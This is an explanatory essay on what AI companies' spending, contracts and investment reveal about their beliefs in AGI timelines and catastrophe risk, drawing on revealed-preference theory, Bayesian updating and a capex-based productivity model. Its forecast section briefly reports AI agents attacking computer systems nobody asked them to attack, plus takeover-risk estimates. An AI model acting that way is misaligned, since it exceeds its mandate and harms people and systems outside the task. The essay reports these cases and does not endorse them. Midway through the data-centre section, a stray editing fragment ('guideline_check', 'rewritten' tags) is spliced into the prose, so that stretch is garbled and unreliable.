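# What corporate spending, insurance and contracts reveal about beliefs in advanced AI

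## How can a company's spending or contracts show what it believes?

A revealed belief is an expectation that an observer infers from a costly choice, whereas a stated forecast is what a person or organisation says will happen. Executives and scientists in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work, and some warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Making these forecasts puts little money at risk. But the same people and their companies also buy chips, lease data centres, borrow money and grant shares to employees, while insurers decide which AI losses they will pay for. Those choices lose money if the expectations behind them turn out wrong.

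The people making these choices have different information. Insiders, such as executives and researchers at AI labs, have non-public knowledge of AI progress. Insurers and most investors are outsiders, who judge the technology from what the labs publish and sell. The chip makers, cloud companies and lenders that supply the labs are in between. A supplier may know how much computing power a lab has ordered without knowing what its unreleased models can do.

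Anthropic's example shows why it is hard to infer a company's beliefs from its spending or contracts. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and 90% odds within ten. That April, Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over the following ten years.

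An observer could read the contract as a sign that Amodei privately doubts the forecast, since it seems odd to plan a decade of cloud spending if the economy is about to change beyond recognition. It could equally signal great confidence, because a company needs to expect enormous demand before it promises that much money. The observer has to know what Anthropic wants, what else it could have done and who pays if the demand never comes to choose between these readings.

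### From preferences to beliefs

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of unobservable quantities such as utility (a number for how much someone values an outcome) and work from choices alone. Later economists showed that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising some utility function, and how to construct that function from a finite list of purchases.

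Choices depend on both wants and beliefs, so an observer must know one to infer the other. Beck calls this problem with the method the argument from belief. For example, a diner who orders falafel reveals a taste for vegetarian food only if the diner believes that falafel is vegetarian.

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage used bets to infer beliefs. If a gambler prefers more money to less and bets on one horse rather than another, the gambler presumably thinks that horse is more likely to win. But as Tsakas (2023) notes, choices identify beliefs only if the observer first assumes the chooser's utility function, which describes what the chooser wants.

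Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, shows that bets can mislead an observer who wrongly assumes that money matters equally to the bettor whatever happens. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Smith, who is a surgeon, thinks the chances are even. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, including money. When offered bets on the operation, he therefore values a dollar paid if she lives at twice a dollar paid if she dies. An observer who assumes that money matters equally to him either way will conclude that he puts her chances of survival at two in three. Smith breaks none of Savage's rules of consistent choice, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from his bets. The only inference Baccelli finds that needs no assumption about wants is that people who care what they would receive in some event must give that event a probability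 above zero. Baccelli later argued in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that the problem can be solved, even when the chooser has no influence over the event.

People usually assume that companies want profit. This assumption seems reasonable for a cloud provider but is less reliable for a lab whose founders say they are pursuing a mission, because such a lab might pay for computing power that it expects to lose money on.

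### What a single purchase can show

Suppose a firm pays a cost C now and receives a payoff V if AI succeeds, and nothing if it fails. Write p for the probability that the firm gives to success. A firm that cares only about its average profit buys when

pV > C, or equivalently p > C/V.

With C = 100 and V = 500, the purchase shows that p is at least 20%, but not whether it is 21% or 95%. This bound depends on V, which the observer usually has to guess. The bound falls to 10% if the firm expects a payoff of 1,000 and rises to 80% if it expects 125. A firm that sees a small chance of a giant market can place the same order for chips as a firm that is nearly certain of a small one, so an observer can't separate probability from payoff by looking at one purchase.

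The bound falls further if the asset keeps some value after a failure. A data centre built for AGI can still serve ordinary customers. If it would still be worth 60 after a failure, the firm risks only 40 to gain 400, and it buys at any probability of success above about 9% (40 divided by 440).

Purchases that the firm turns down help set an upper limit on p. Suppose a second block of chips would have cost another 100 and added only 150 to the payoff. Buying it makes sense only if p is above 67%. Given those payoffs, a firm that buys the first block but declines the second has a p between 20% and 67%. But firms also decline purchases for reasons other than doubt. Amodei, for instance, said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).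 An order sized that way reflects a bad case that the company wants to survive, and its central forecast may be much higher.

Share prices have the same weakness. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated the revenue that would justify the valuations at which investors bought into OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($965 billion). If investors discount future money at 15% a year and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, the two need a combined $2.79 trillion a year by the tenth year. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, they need $733 billion. The same valuations therefore fit revenue forecasts that differ almost fourfold, and Peterson says the calculation cannot establish what investors expected.

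People sometimes buy protection against outcomes they don't want, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a forum post, quotes the blogger Noah Smith's point that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Smith was replying to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had called a bet "a tax on bullshit". *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents largely wrote to Chen's specification, applies Smith's idea to AI shares. The investors in its model fear an AI "singularity" that would take away their own consumption. They cannot buy into private AI companies, so they pay extra for listed AI shares, which would gain in that event. The share prices in the model therefore partly reflect this fear, not just optimism about AI.

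### A choice as evidence

The threshold calculation shows what a chooser must believe for the choice to make sense. An observer can also use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to account for how often people with different beliefs would make the same choice.

In a hypothetical group of 100 executives, 20 have short timelines, meaning they expect AGI soon. Each is considering a large contract. If 60% of those with short timelines would sign and 30% of the others would, 12 of the first group and 24 of the second sign. Of the 36 who sign, 12 have short timelines, so seeing an executive sign should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the executive has short timelines from 20% to 33%. In terms of odds, the signature doubles 1:4 to 2:4 because executives with short timelines are twice as likely to sign.

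Now suppose that 60% of each group would sign. Of the 60 signers, 12 have short timelines and 48 don't, so the share with short timelines is still 20% and the observer has learned nothing. The amount of money in the contract matters only if a larger amount would deter one group more than the other.

Anthropic's deal with Amazon provides almost no evidence about when the company expects AGI, though it is better evidence that the company expects demand to last. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that growth was straining its infrastructure. An executive who expected AGI in 2045 would also have wanted the capacity if they expected ordinary customers to keep buying.

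Several contracts can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an observer gives short AI timelines a 20% chance. Two independent signings, each twice as likely if timelines are short, should raise that to 50%. If the second executive only copied the first, the estimate should rise only to 33%, the same as after one signing. Much of the AI build-out involves a few companies watching one another closely, so counting each deal as independent overstates the evidence.

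### Which choices are informative

How much an observer can learn from a company's choice depends on five things: how much would be lost if the belief behind it is wrong, who would bear that loss, whether the company can undo the choice, who made it and what they knew, and whether someone with a rival belief would have chosen differently.

Anthropic would be in serious trouble if its expectations were wrong and demand stalled. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Sebastian Herrera and Kahn (2026) found at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases from its main partners in the company's S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic must pay for many of these purchases no matter how little it uses. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and many customers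 can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Companies can back out of some spending commitments much more easily than others, and headline figures don't show this. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September 2026, puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon at $110 billion through April 2036, which it must pay regardless of usage. Anthropic is also to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Three months at the full rate come to $3.75 billion, which is the more relevant sum for judging what Anthropic believes about 2029.

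Who bears the loss also depends on limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. If the owners fund the earlier purchase (C = 100, V = 500) with 20 of their own money and an interest-free loan of 80, they keep 420 after repaying the loan if AI succeeds. If it fails, they lose 20 and the lender loses 80. The purchase is then worthwhile for the owners at any probability of success above about 5%, compared with 20% without the loan. If lenders understand the odds and charge enough interest to break even on average, the owners' threshold returns to exactly 20%. Borrowing therefore distorts the signal mainly when lenders know less than the borrower or misjudge the risk.

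No such correction exists for harm to the public. A company that caused damage worth many times its assets would go bankrupt without paying for most of it, and people who never dealt with the company would have had no chance to charge it for the risk beforehand. So its owners may go ahead even if they think a disaster is fairly likely.

Losses are also hard to trace when suppliers own part of their customer. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when, alongside the cloud deal, it invested another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Peterson notes that such an investor can gain from selling computing services as well as from its shares. Amazon's investment is therefore weaker evidence about Anthropic's value than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

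Insiders who decide on a company's spending or contracts have better information than outsiders, but they also have reasons to mislead, since a lab that sounds confident can raise money and hire more easily. Some choices may not reflect any worked-out belief. Amodei told Patel that some rival companies seemed to "have not written down the spreadsheet", meaning that they do not understand the risks they are taking. Amodei is a competitor, so his claim deserves somewhat less weight, but a contract signed on a whim would reveal very little about what the company believes.

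Insiders can also influence the outcome. Bets can measure beliefs because, as Baccelli observes, a bettor normally tries to benefit from what happens in the world without otherwise changing it. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) examines bettors who can change the odds of the event they are betting on. A lab that buys computing power is in that position, since more of it may bring AGI nearer.

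### Racing, copying and lack of money

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND treat the largest technology companies' spending as an implicit forecast of AGI. They put that spending at more than $300 billion a year, compared with about $500 million over a decade for Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom. They see real "skin in the game" but give three reasons for caution. The biggest spenders are often also the companies making the boldest predictions, so the spending does not independently confirm the predictions. These companies also have few other investments that look as attractive, and they may be spending because they fear a rival will reach AGI first.

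That fear can lead a company to spend as much as a more confident company would without it. Suppose a firm that stays out would lose 500 of its existing business if a rival succeeded with AI. If AI succeeds, buying now brings in 500 and saves 500, so the same outlay of 100 makes sense at a probability of 10% instead of 20%.

Copying also weakens the evidence. A manager who misses a boom that every competitor joined will have to explain it to the board, while losing money along with everyone else is easier to defend. Managers in that position will tend to sign the same kinds of contracts as their rivals, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

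Modest spending, by contrast, is poor evidence that a company doubts AGI is near. A small lab that was certain of AGI within two years could not spend a trillion dollars on chips, because nobody would lend it the money. Even a large lab may hold back because, as Amodei argues, being wrong by a single year could bankrupt it.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Some beliefs leave hardly any trace in investment choices, even when strongly held. Baccelli gives the example of a local expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election, but who sees that victory as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on it, so someone who watched only her bets would conclude that she gives the candidate no chance.

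Human extinction is the extreme case, because if everyone dies, neither the investment nor the money saved by not investing is worth anything. For the purchase with C = 100 and V = 500, one executive might assign a 20% probability to commercial success, 80% to failure and zero to extinction. Another might assign 10% to success, 40% to failure and 50% to extinction. The second executive considers only the outcomes with survivors, where the probability of success is 10 in 50, or 20%. Both executives are therefore exactly at the threshold for investing, and an observer cannot tell which of them expects no chance of extinction and which expects a 50% chance.

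Spending can also understate a company's belief in AI if the company expects abundance. Suppose AI succeeds so completely that everybody is rich and an extra dollar gives a tenth of the satisfaction it gives today. The net gain of 400 then counts as 40, while the possible loss of 100 still counts in full, because it would happen in an ordinary world where money matters. Investing makes sense only if the probability of success is above about 71%. An executive who is 60% sure of such a future will decline the purchase and look like a sceptic.

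People can partly get around this problem. An investor can profit before AGI arrives if others come to expect it too and bid up the price of the investor's assets, but this is a bet on other people's opinions as much as on AI. Someone who expects money to stop being useful can also spend more and save less now, which is why some economists look for such beliefs in interest rates.

### Dates, profits and catastrophe

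Much confusion about AI spending comes from failing to separate beliefs about when AGI will arrive, how much money particular companies will make from it, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. A person's view on one of these questions does not determine their view on the others.

Amodei thinks the technology might arrive in one or two years, but that the trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one or two years, or possibly five. Two executives who expect the technology at the same time but disagree about that delay would sign very different contracts. Long-run profits matter even more for share prices. In Peterson's main calculation, about three quarters of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic comes from cash that they would earn after the tenth year. An investor who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2028 and that competition would then wipe out the labs' margins would not pay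 those prices.

Spending reveals even less about a company's views on catastrophe. Amodei's January 2026 essay, which said that powerful AI might be one to two years away, also described it as possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic kept building it. That decision doesn't show whether the warning was sincere, because a person who believes that rivals will build the same systems anyway may judge that staying out would do little to reduce the danger. Evidence of beliefs about catastrophe has to come from choices whose payoff changes if one happens, made by someone who expects to still be there and solvent when claims are filed. Insurers make such choices whenever they decide what a policy will cover.

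## What do insiders say they expect?

Amodei has given unusually detailed forecasts for the head of an AI lab. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated a definition of "powerful AI" from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

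In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In his interview with Patel in February 2026, he called 2026 or 2027 a hunch that could be off by a year or two, and gave even odds that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years. He later raised his probability that it would arrive within ten years from 90% to between 95% and 99%. His main doubts were about a shock such as an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel.

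Anthropic's official prediction was bolder: that AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, using a more precise definition that others could check later.

Amodei also told Patel that he could hardly imagine AI revenue failing to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, and that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and in under four at 20%.

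On a 2023 podcast, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through deliberate misuse, at 10% to 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but many disasters of that size would leave survivors. The range also has no deadline, so it can't be turned into a yearly risk.

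That September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a narrower risk that could arrive sooner. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

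### Other executives

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the most cautious of them. He has spoken of AGI starting to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail, so the date is a target and not quite a forecast.

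Elon Musk, who founded the AI lab xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "now in sight", but gave no year. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "benchmark hacking" in a February 2025 podcast interview, and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10%.

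All these statements are at least ten months old. Amodei says AI progress has sped up drastically since about summer 2026, so the executives may now expect these systems sooner.

### Forecasters who sell no AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

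Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. They then extended several trends, most of which pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, gave a median date of February 2027.

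The group's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. Eli Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, then gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one that METR's report implied three months later. The group could be surprised that badly again, and because its new forecast depends heavily on information from inside one lab, it is not an independent check on what insiders say.

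Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition does not require it.

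A week later, Christiano said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover that soon would need superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence arriving within the year would have a roughly 30% or greater chance of taking over before the year ended. He put the chance of takeover within three years near 50% if labs took no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). An older post of his, summarised by the Longterm Wiki, put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

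Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, so he is no longer purely an outsider. He told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who organises the lectures, told the BBC that putting the chance of human extinction at 10% was "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

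Larger groups have forecast later dates, but their best-known forecasts are old. At the end of 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 2031 for a version of AGI that must also be able to assemble a model car. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Asking instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation moved that date 69 years, to 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same world.

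### The case for slower change

Patel made a good case to Amodei for longer timelines. Companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, although hiring is slow and risky. An AI worker should be easier to take on, since it can read a firm's files in minutes and the firm can copy one that it already trusts. Patel argued that if companies still prefer people, it is most likely because the models can't yet do the jobs, and he thought the "country of geniuses" was a long way off. Amodei replied that large firms need time for legal review, security permissions and reorganisation, and that Anthropic's revenue had still grown about tenfold a year.

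The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

Patel raised the point again in November 2026, when he asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slow sales are good evidence against a sudden economic boom, but weaker evidence about whether AI can do research, because a lab could automate its own research well before most companies had reorganised around AI. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

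### Different events behind similar dates

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" exists | Even odds in 1–3 years; 90% in ten | None stated |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | AI revenue in the trillions | Before 2030 | None stated |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | Economy doubles every 4–7 years (10–20% growth) | Possible; no date | Powerful AI exists |
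| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | By the end of 2027 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano to Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Christiano to Patel, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year | None; higher if labs race |

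Nearly all the forecasts in the table are compatible. For example, an automated researcher might arrive in 2027 and revenue might reach trillions in 2029 without an AI takeover. A forecast's conditions also matter when comparing it with spending. Lifland and colleagues predict what happens if nobody deliberately slows AI development, while a company signing a ten-year contract has to allow for the chance that governments or the labs will slow it.

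### Who gains from bold or quiet forecasts

Confident forecasts help a lab raise money and hire. Warnings that its product might escape human control can help too, because they imply that the product is powerful. Warnings may also lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain.

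But talk of catastrophe can also bring lawsuits, strict regulation and frightened customers. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He was accusing his competitors among others, so this is weak evidence about what they privately believe. Still, a lab can most easily sell AI that will arrive soon and be safe. An executive who says that it will arrive soon and may be disastrous weakens that sales pitch, which makes the warning somewhat more credible.

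Forecasters outside the labs have motives too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and a 2027 date makes that far more urgent than a 2035 one. The group also stands to lose credibility quickly if it is wrong, since anyone can check a 2027 forecast within about a year.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight. Christiano, while on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. That would hurt OpenAI, at least in the short run. Amodei's September proposal goes only partly against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. But the proposed limits on the pace of progress would also bind its rivals, so supporting them would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone.

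### Which statements carry legal risk

Almost all these forecasts come from podcasts, essays and talks, where a sincere prediction that turns out wrong has few legal consequences. By contrast, investors can sue over material errors or omissions in an S-1, so lawyers tend to include even remote risks. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase with no date or probability.

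US law offers a test of sincerity. In a 2015 case about the healthcare company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion in this kind of filing is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can sue if the company did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that made it misleading. Observers of AI labs have a similar question, whether the labs believe what they say, but proving that a lab doesn't would usually take internal records.

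Fraud law also covers what companies tell private investors. Patel said to Amodei that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028, and Amodei called such dates the company's best attempt under great uncertainty. But a profit forecast is weak evidence of when Anthropic expects AGI.

Testimony to Congress is an exception, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic released a new model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people in this way.

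## What does the amount spent on data centres imply?

The largest bets on AI are data centres and the chips inside them. Accountants call spending on such long-lived assets capital expenditure, or capex. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capex of five US companies: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they spent $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts available in June 2026 totalled about $755 billion for that year.

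These totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but spending was flat until 2023 and AI accounts for most of the growth since. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of US economic output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecoms investment in the late 1990s, though some of the money in the forecast goes abroad.

Newer figures are a little higher. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the spending forecasts the companies gave investors, after their third-quarter results in October. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, compared with the $690 billion Wachter and Wachter used for the same four companies. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion, according to *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026), but its financial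 year runs to May 2027, so its figure can't be added directly to the others.

block's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The research firm TrendForce forecasts $957 billion of capital spending in 2026 by the same five companies plus China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the nine to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

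| Total | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | $755 billion | $1,090 billion (their own estimate) |
| Company guidance, October 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | More than 2026, no figure |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | The five US companies plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1,500 billion |

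Part of the increase pays for more expensive equipment. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow by only about 36%. That would raise revenue per server by roughly 41%. Memory shortages explain some of the rise, and buyers are also moving to larger systems.

### From spending to belief

Wachter and Wachter start from a standard rule in economics that a firm keeps adding equipment as long as the next dollar's worth earns more than it costs to own. The yearly cost is the return that investors require plus the value that the equipment loses through wear and obsolescence. They set the required return at 15% and the loss of value at 25%, which corresponds to a four-year life. The last dollar of equipment must therefore earn 40 cents a year.

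Each extra server earns a bit less than the one before, so a firm stops buying when the next one would earn under 40 cents. If AI becomes more productive, every server earns more and the firm buys more of them before stopping. In the model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to productivity, so an observer who sees firms aiming for twice as much equipment can infer that they think productivity has doubled.

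To keep the arithmetic simple, Wachter and Wachter assume that productivity jumped just before 2024. Firms then buy all the extra equipment in the first year and spend the next three years replacing what wears out. Write K for the value of the equipment at the start, d for the share lost each year and M for the productivity multiple. Total investment I over the four years 2024–2027 is

I = dK + (M − 1)K + 3dMK.

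The first term replaces worn-out equipment in the first year, the second pays for the expansion, and the third covers replacements over the following three years. Solving for M gives

M = (I/K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d).

Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their equipment, they must have owned $620 billion of it. Their investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including the estimate for 2027. So

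M = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

The companies are spending as though AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. Their equipment grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion, and more than half of the $2,452 billion goes on replacements. At 40 cents per dollar of equipment, it has to earn about $670 billion a year. About $420 billion of that covers wear and obsolescence, leaving $250 billion for investors.

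### How firm is the 2.7?

The result depends on how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, although people dispute how long AI chips really stay useful. With a six-year life, d is one sixth and the starting equipment is worth $930 billion, so

M = (2,452/930 + 0.83) / 1.5 ≈ 2.3.

The multiple falls because the companies must have already owned more equipment, so the same spending is a smaller expansion. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 when they allow for the longer lives of buildings and power equipment. They keep 2.7 as their main figure because they want it to describe a real change in productivity that doesn't vary with depreciation conventions.

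The 2027 capex figure of $1,090 billion is the largest number in the calculation and the least certain. No company had issued a figure for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and recent trends. If 2027 is dropped and the formula is shortened to three years, the multiple is only about 2.0.

Their simplified timing has the opposite effect. Spending actually rose every year, so the companies did not have to replace a full set of new equipment in 2025. Adding each year's investment and subtracting a quarter of the previous year's stock gives about $2,160 billion of equipment at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the initial stock. A range of 2 to 3.5 is therefore a fairer reading of the data than 2.7 alone.

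Cheaper finance could not produce increases this large. If the return investors require had fallen from 15% to 10%, firms in the model would want only about 22% more equipment. The effect of higher chip prices is harder to judge. They lower the estimate because a dollar buys fewer servers, but they also raise it because each server has to earn more to justify its price.

### What the spending data cannot supply

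The multiple is an estimate of how much managers believe productivity has already risen, provided that they are not destroying value. Wachter and Wachter separately assume a 50% chance that AI productivity will jump by the same factor again in 2029, and another 50% chance for 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, citing the wide spread of AGI forecasts. Their more dramatic scenarios therefore use AGI forecasts as an input and can't count as independent evidence for them.

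| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Growth from AI by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The growth figures are totals for the whole period and come on top of ordinary growth. Even the moderate scenario is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economy-wide productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. But the moderate scenario would still hurt chip sellers, because even companies that were right about the first jump would cut their spending to about 60% below the 2027 estimate if no second jump followed.

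Wachter and Wachter put the chance of another jump at 4% in each year after 2030. They infer this from US stock prices, which imply that dividends will grow by about 7% a year in the long run. A 4% annual chance of multiplying productivity by 2.7 produces average growth of about 7%. Their estimate treats the growth that investors expect from the entire market as growth in the AI sector, which is a strong assumption.

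In the model, interest rates also rise because people who expect to be richer save less, although uncertainty about the future encourages some extra saving. Shares have to offer a higher return than safe bonds because they pay best when people are already rich. For moderately cautious investors, Wachter and Wachter report that the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three points. These figures are for an economy that consists almost entirely of AI. With AI at 8% of the economy, the safe rate rises by only about 0.2 points and the extra return on shares barely changes.

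### Amodei's forecast goes further

Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be larger than any of these scenarios allows. Wachter and Wachter interpret it as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year. Together they would add about $52 trillion to annual output, roughly 22 times what the model's AI sector produces at the end of 2027. Reaching that output would take about three more jumps, but the singularity scenario has only two.

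The 300 million is their own guess, since Amodei spoke only of millions of copies. A figure half as large would still exceed two jumps, which together multiply output by about 7. In May 2026, Elon Musk forecast that the economy would probably double within five or six years, which is also well above the 58% growth in the singularity scenario.

The companies' spending is much closer to Amodei's prediction about spending. He told Patel that the industry would be investing "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". If spending by the nine companies in TrendForce's forecast reaches $1.5 trillion in 2027 and grows by another 60% the following year, it would be $2.4 trillion in 2028. That prediction could prove correct even if Amodei is wrong about the geniuses.

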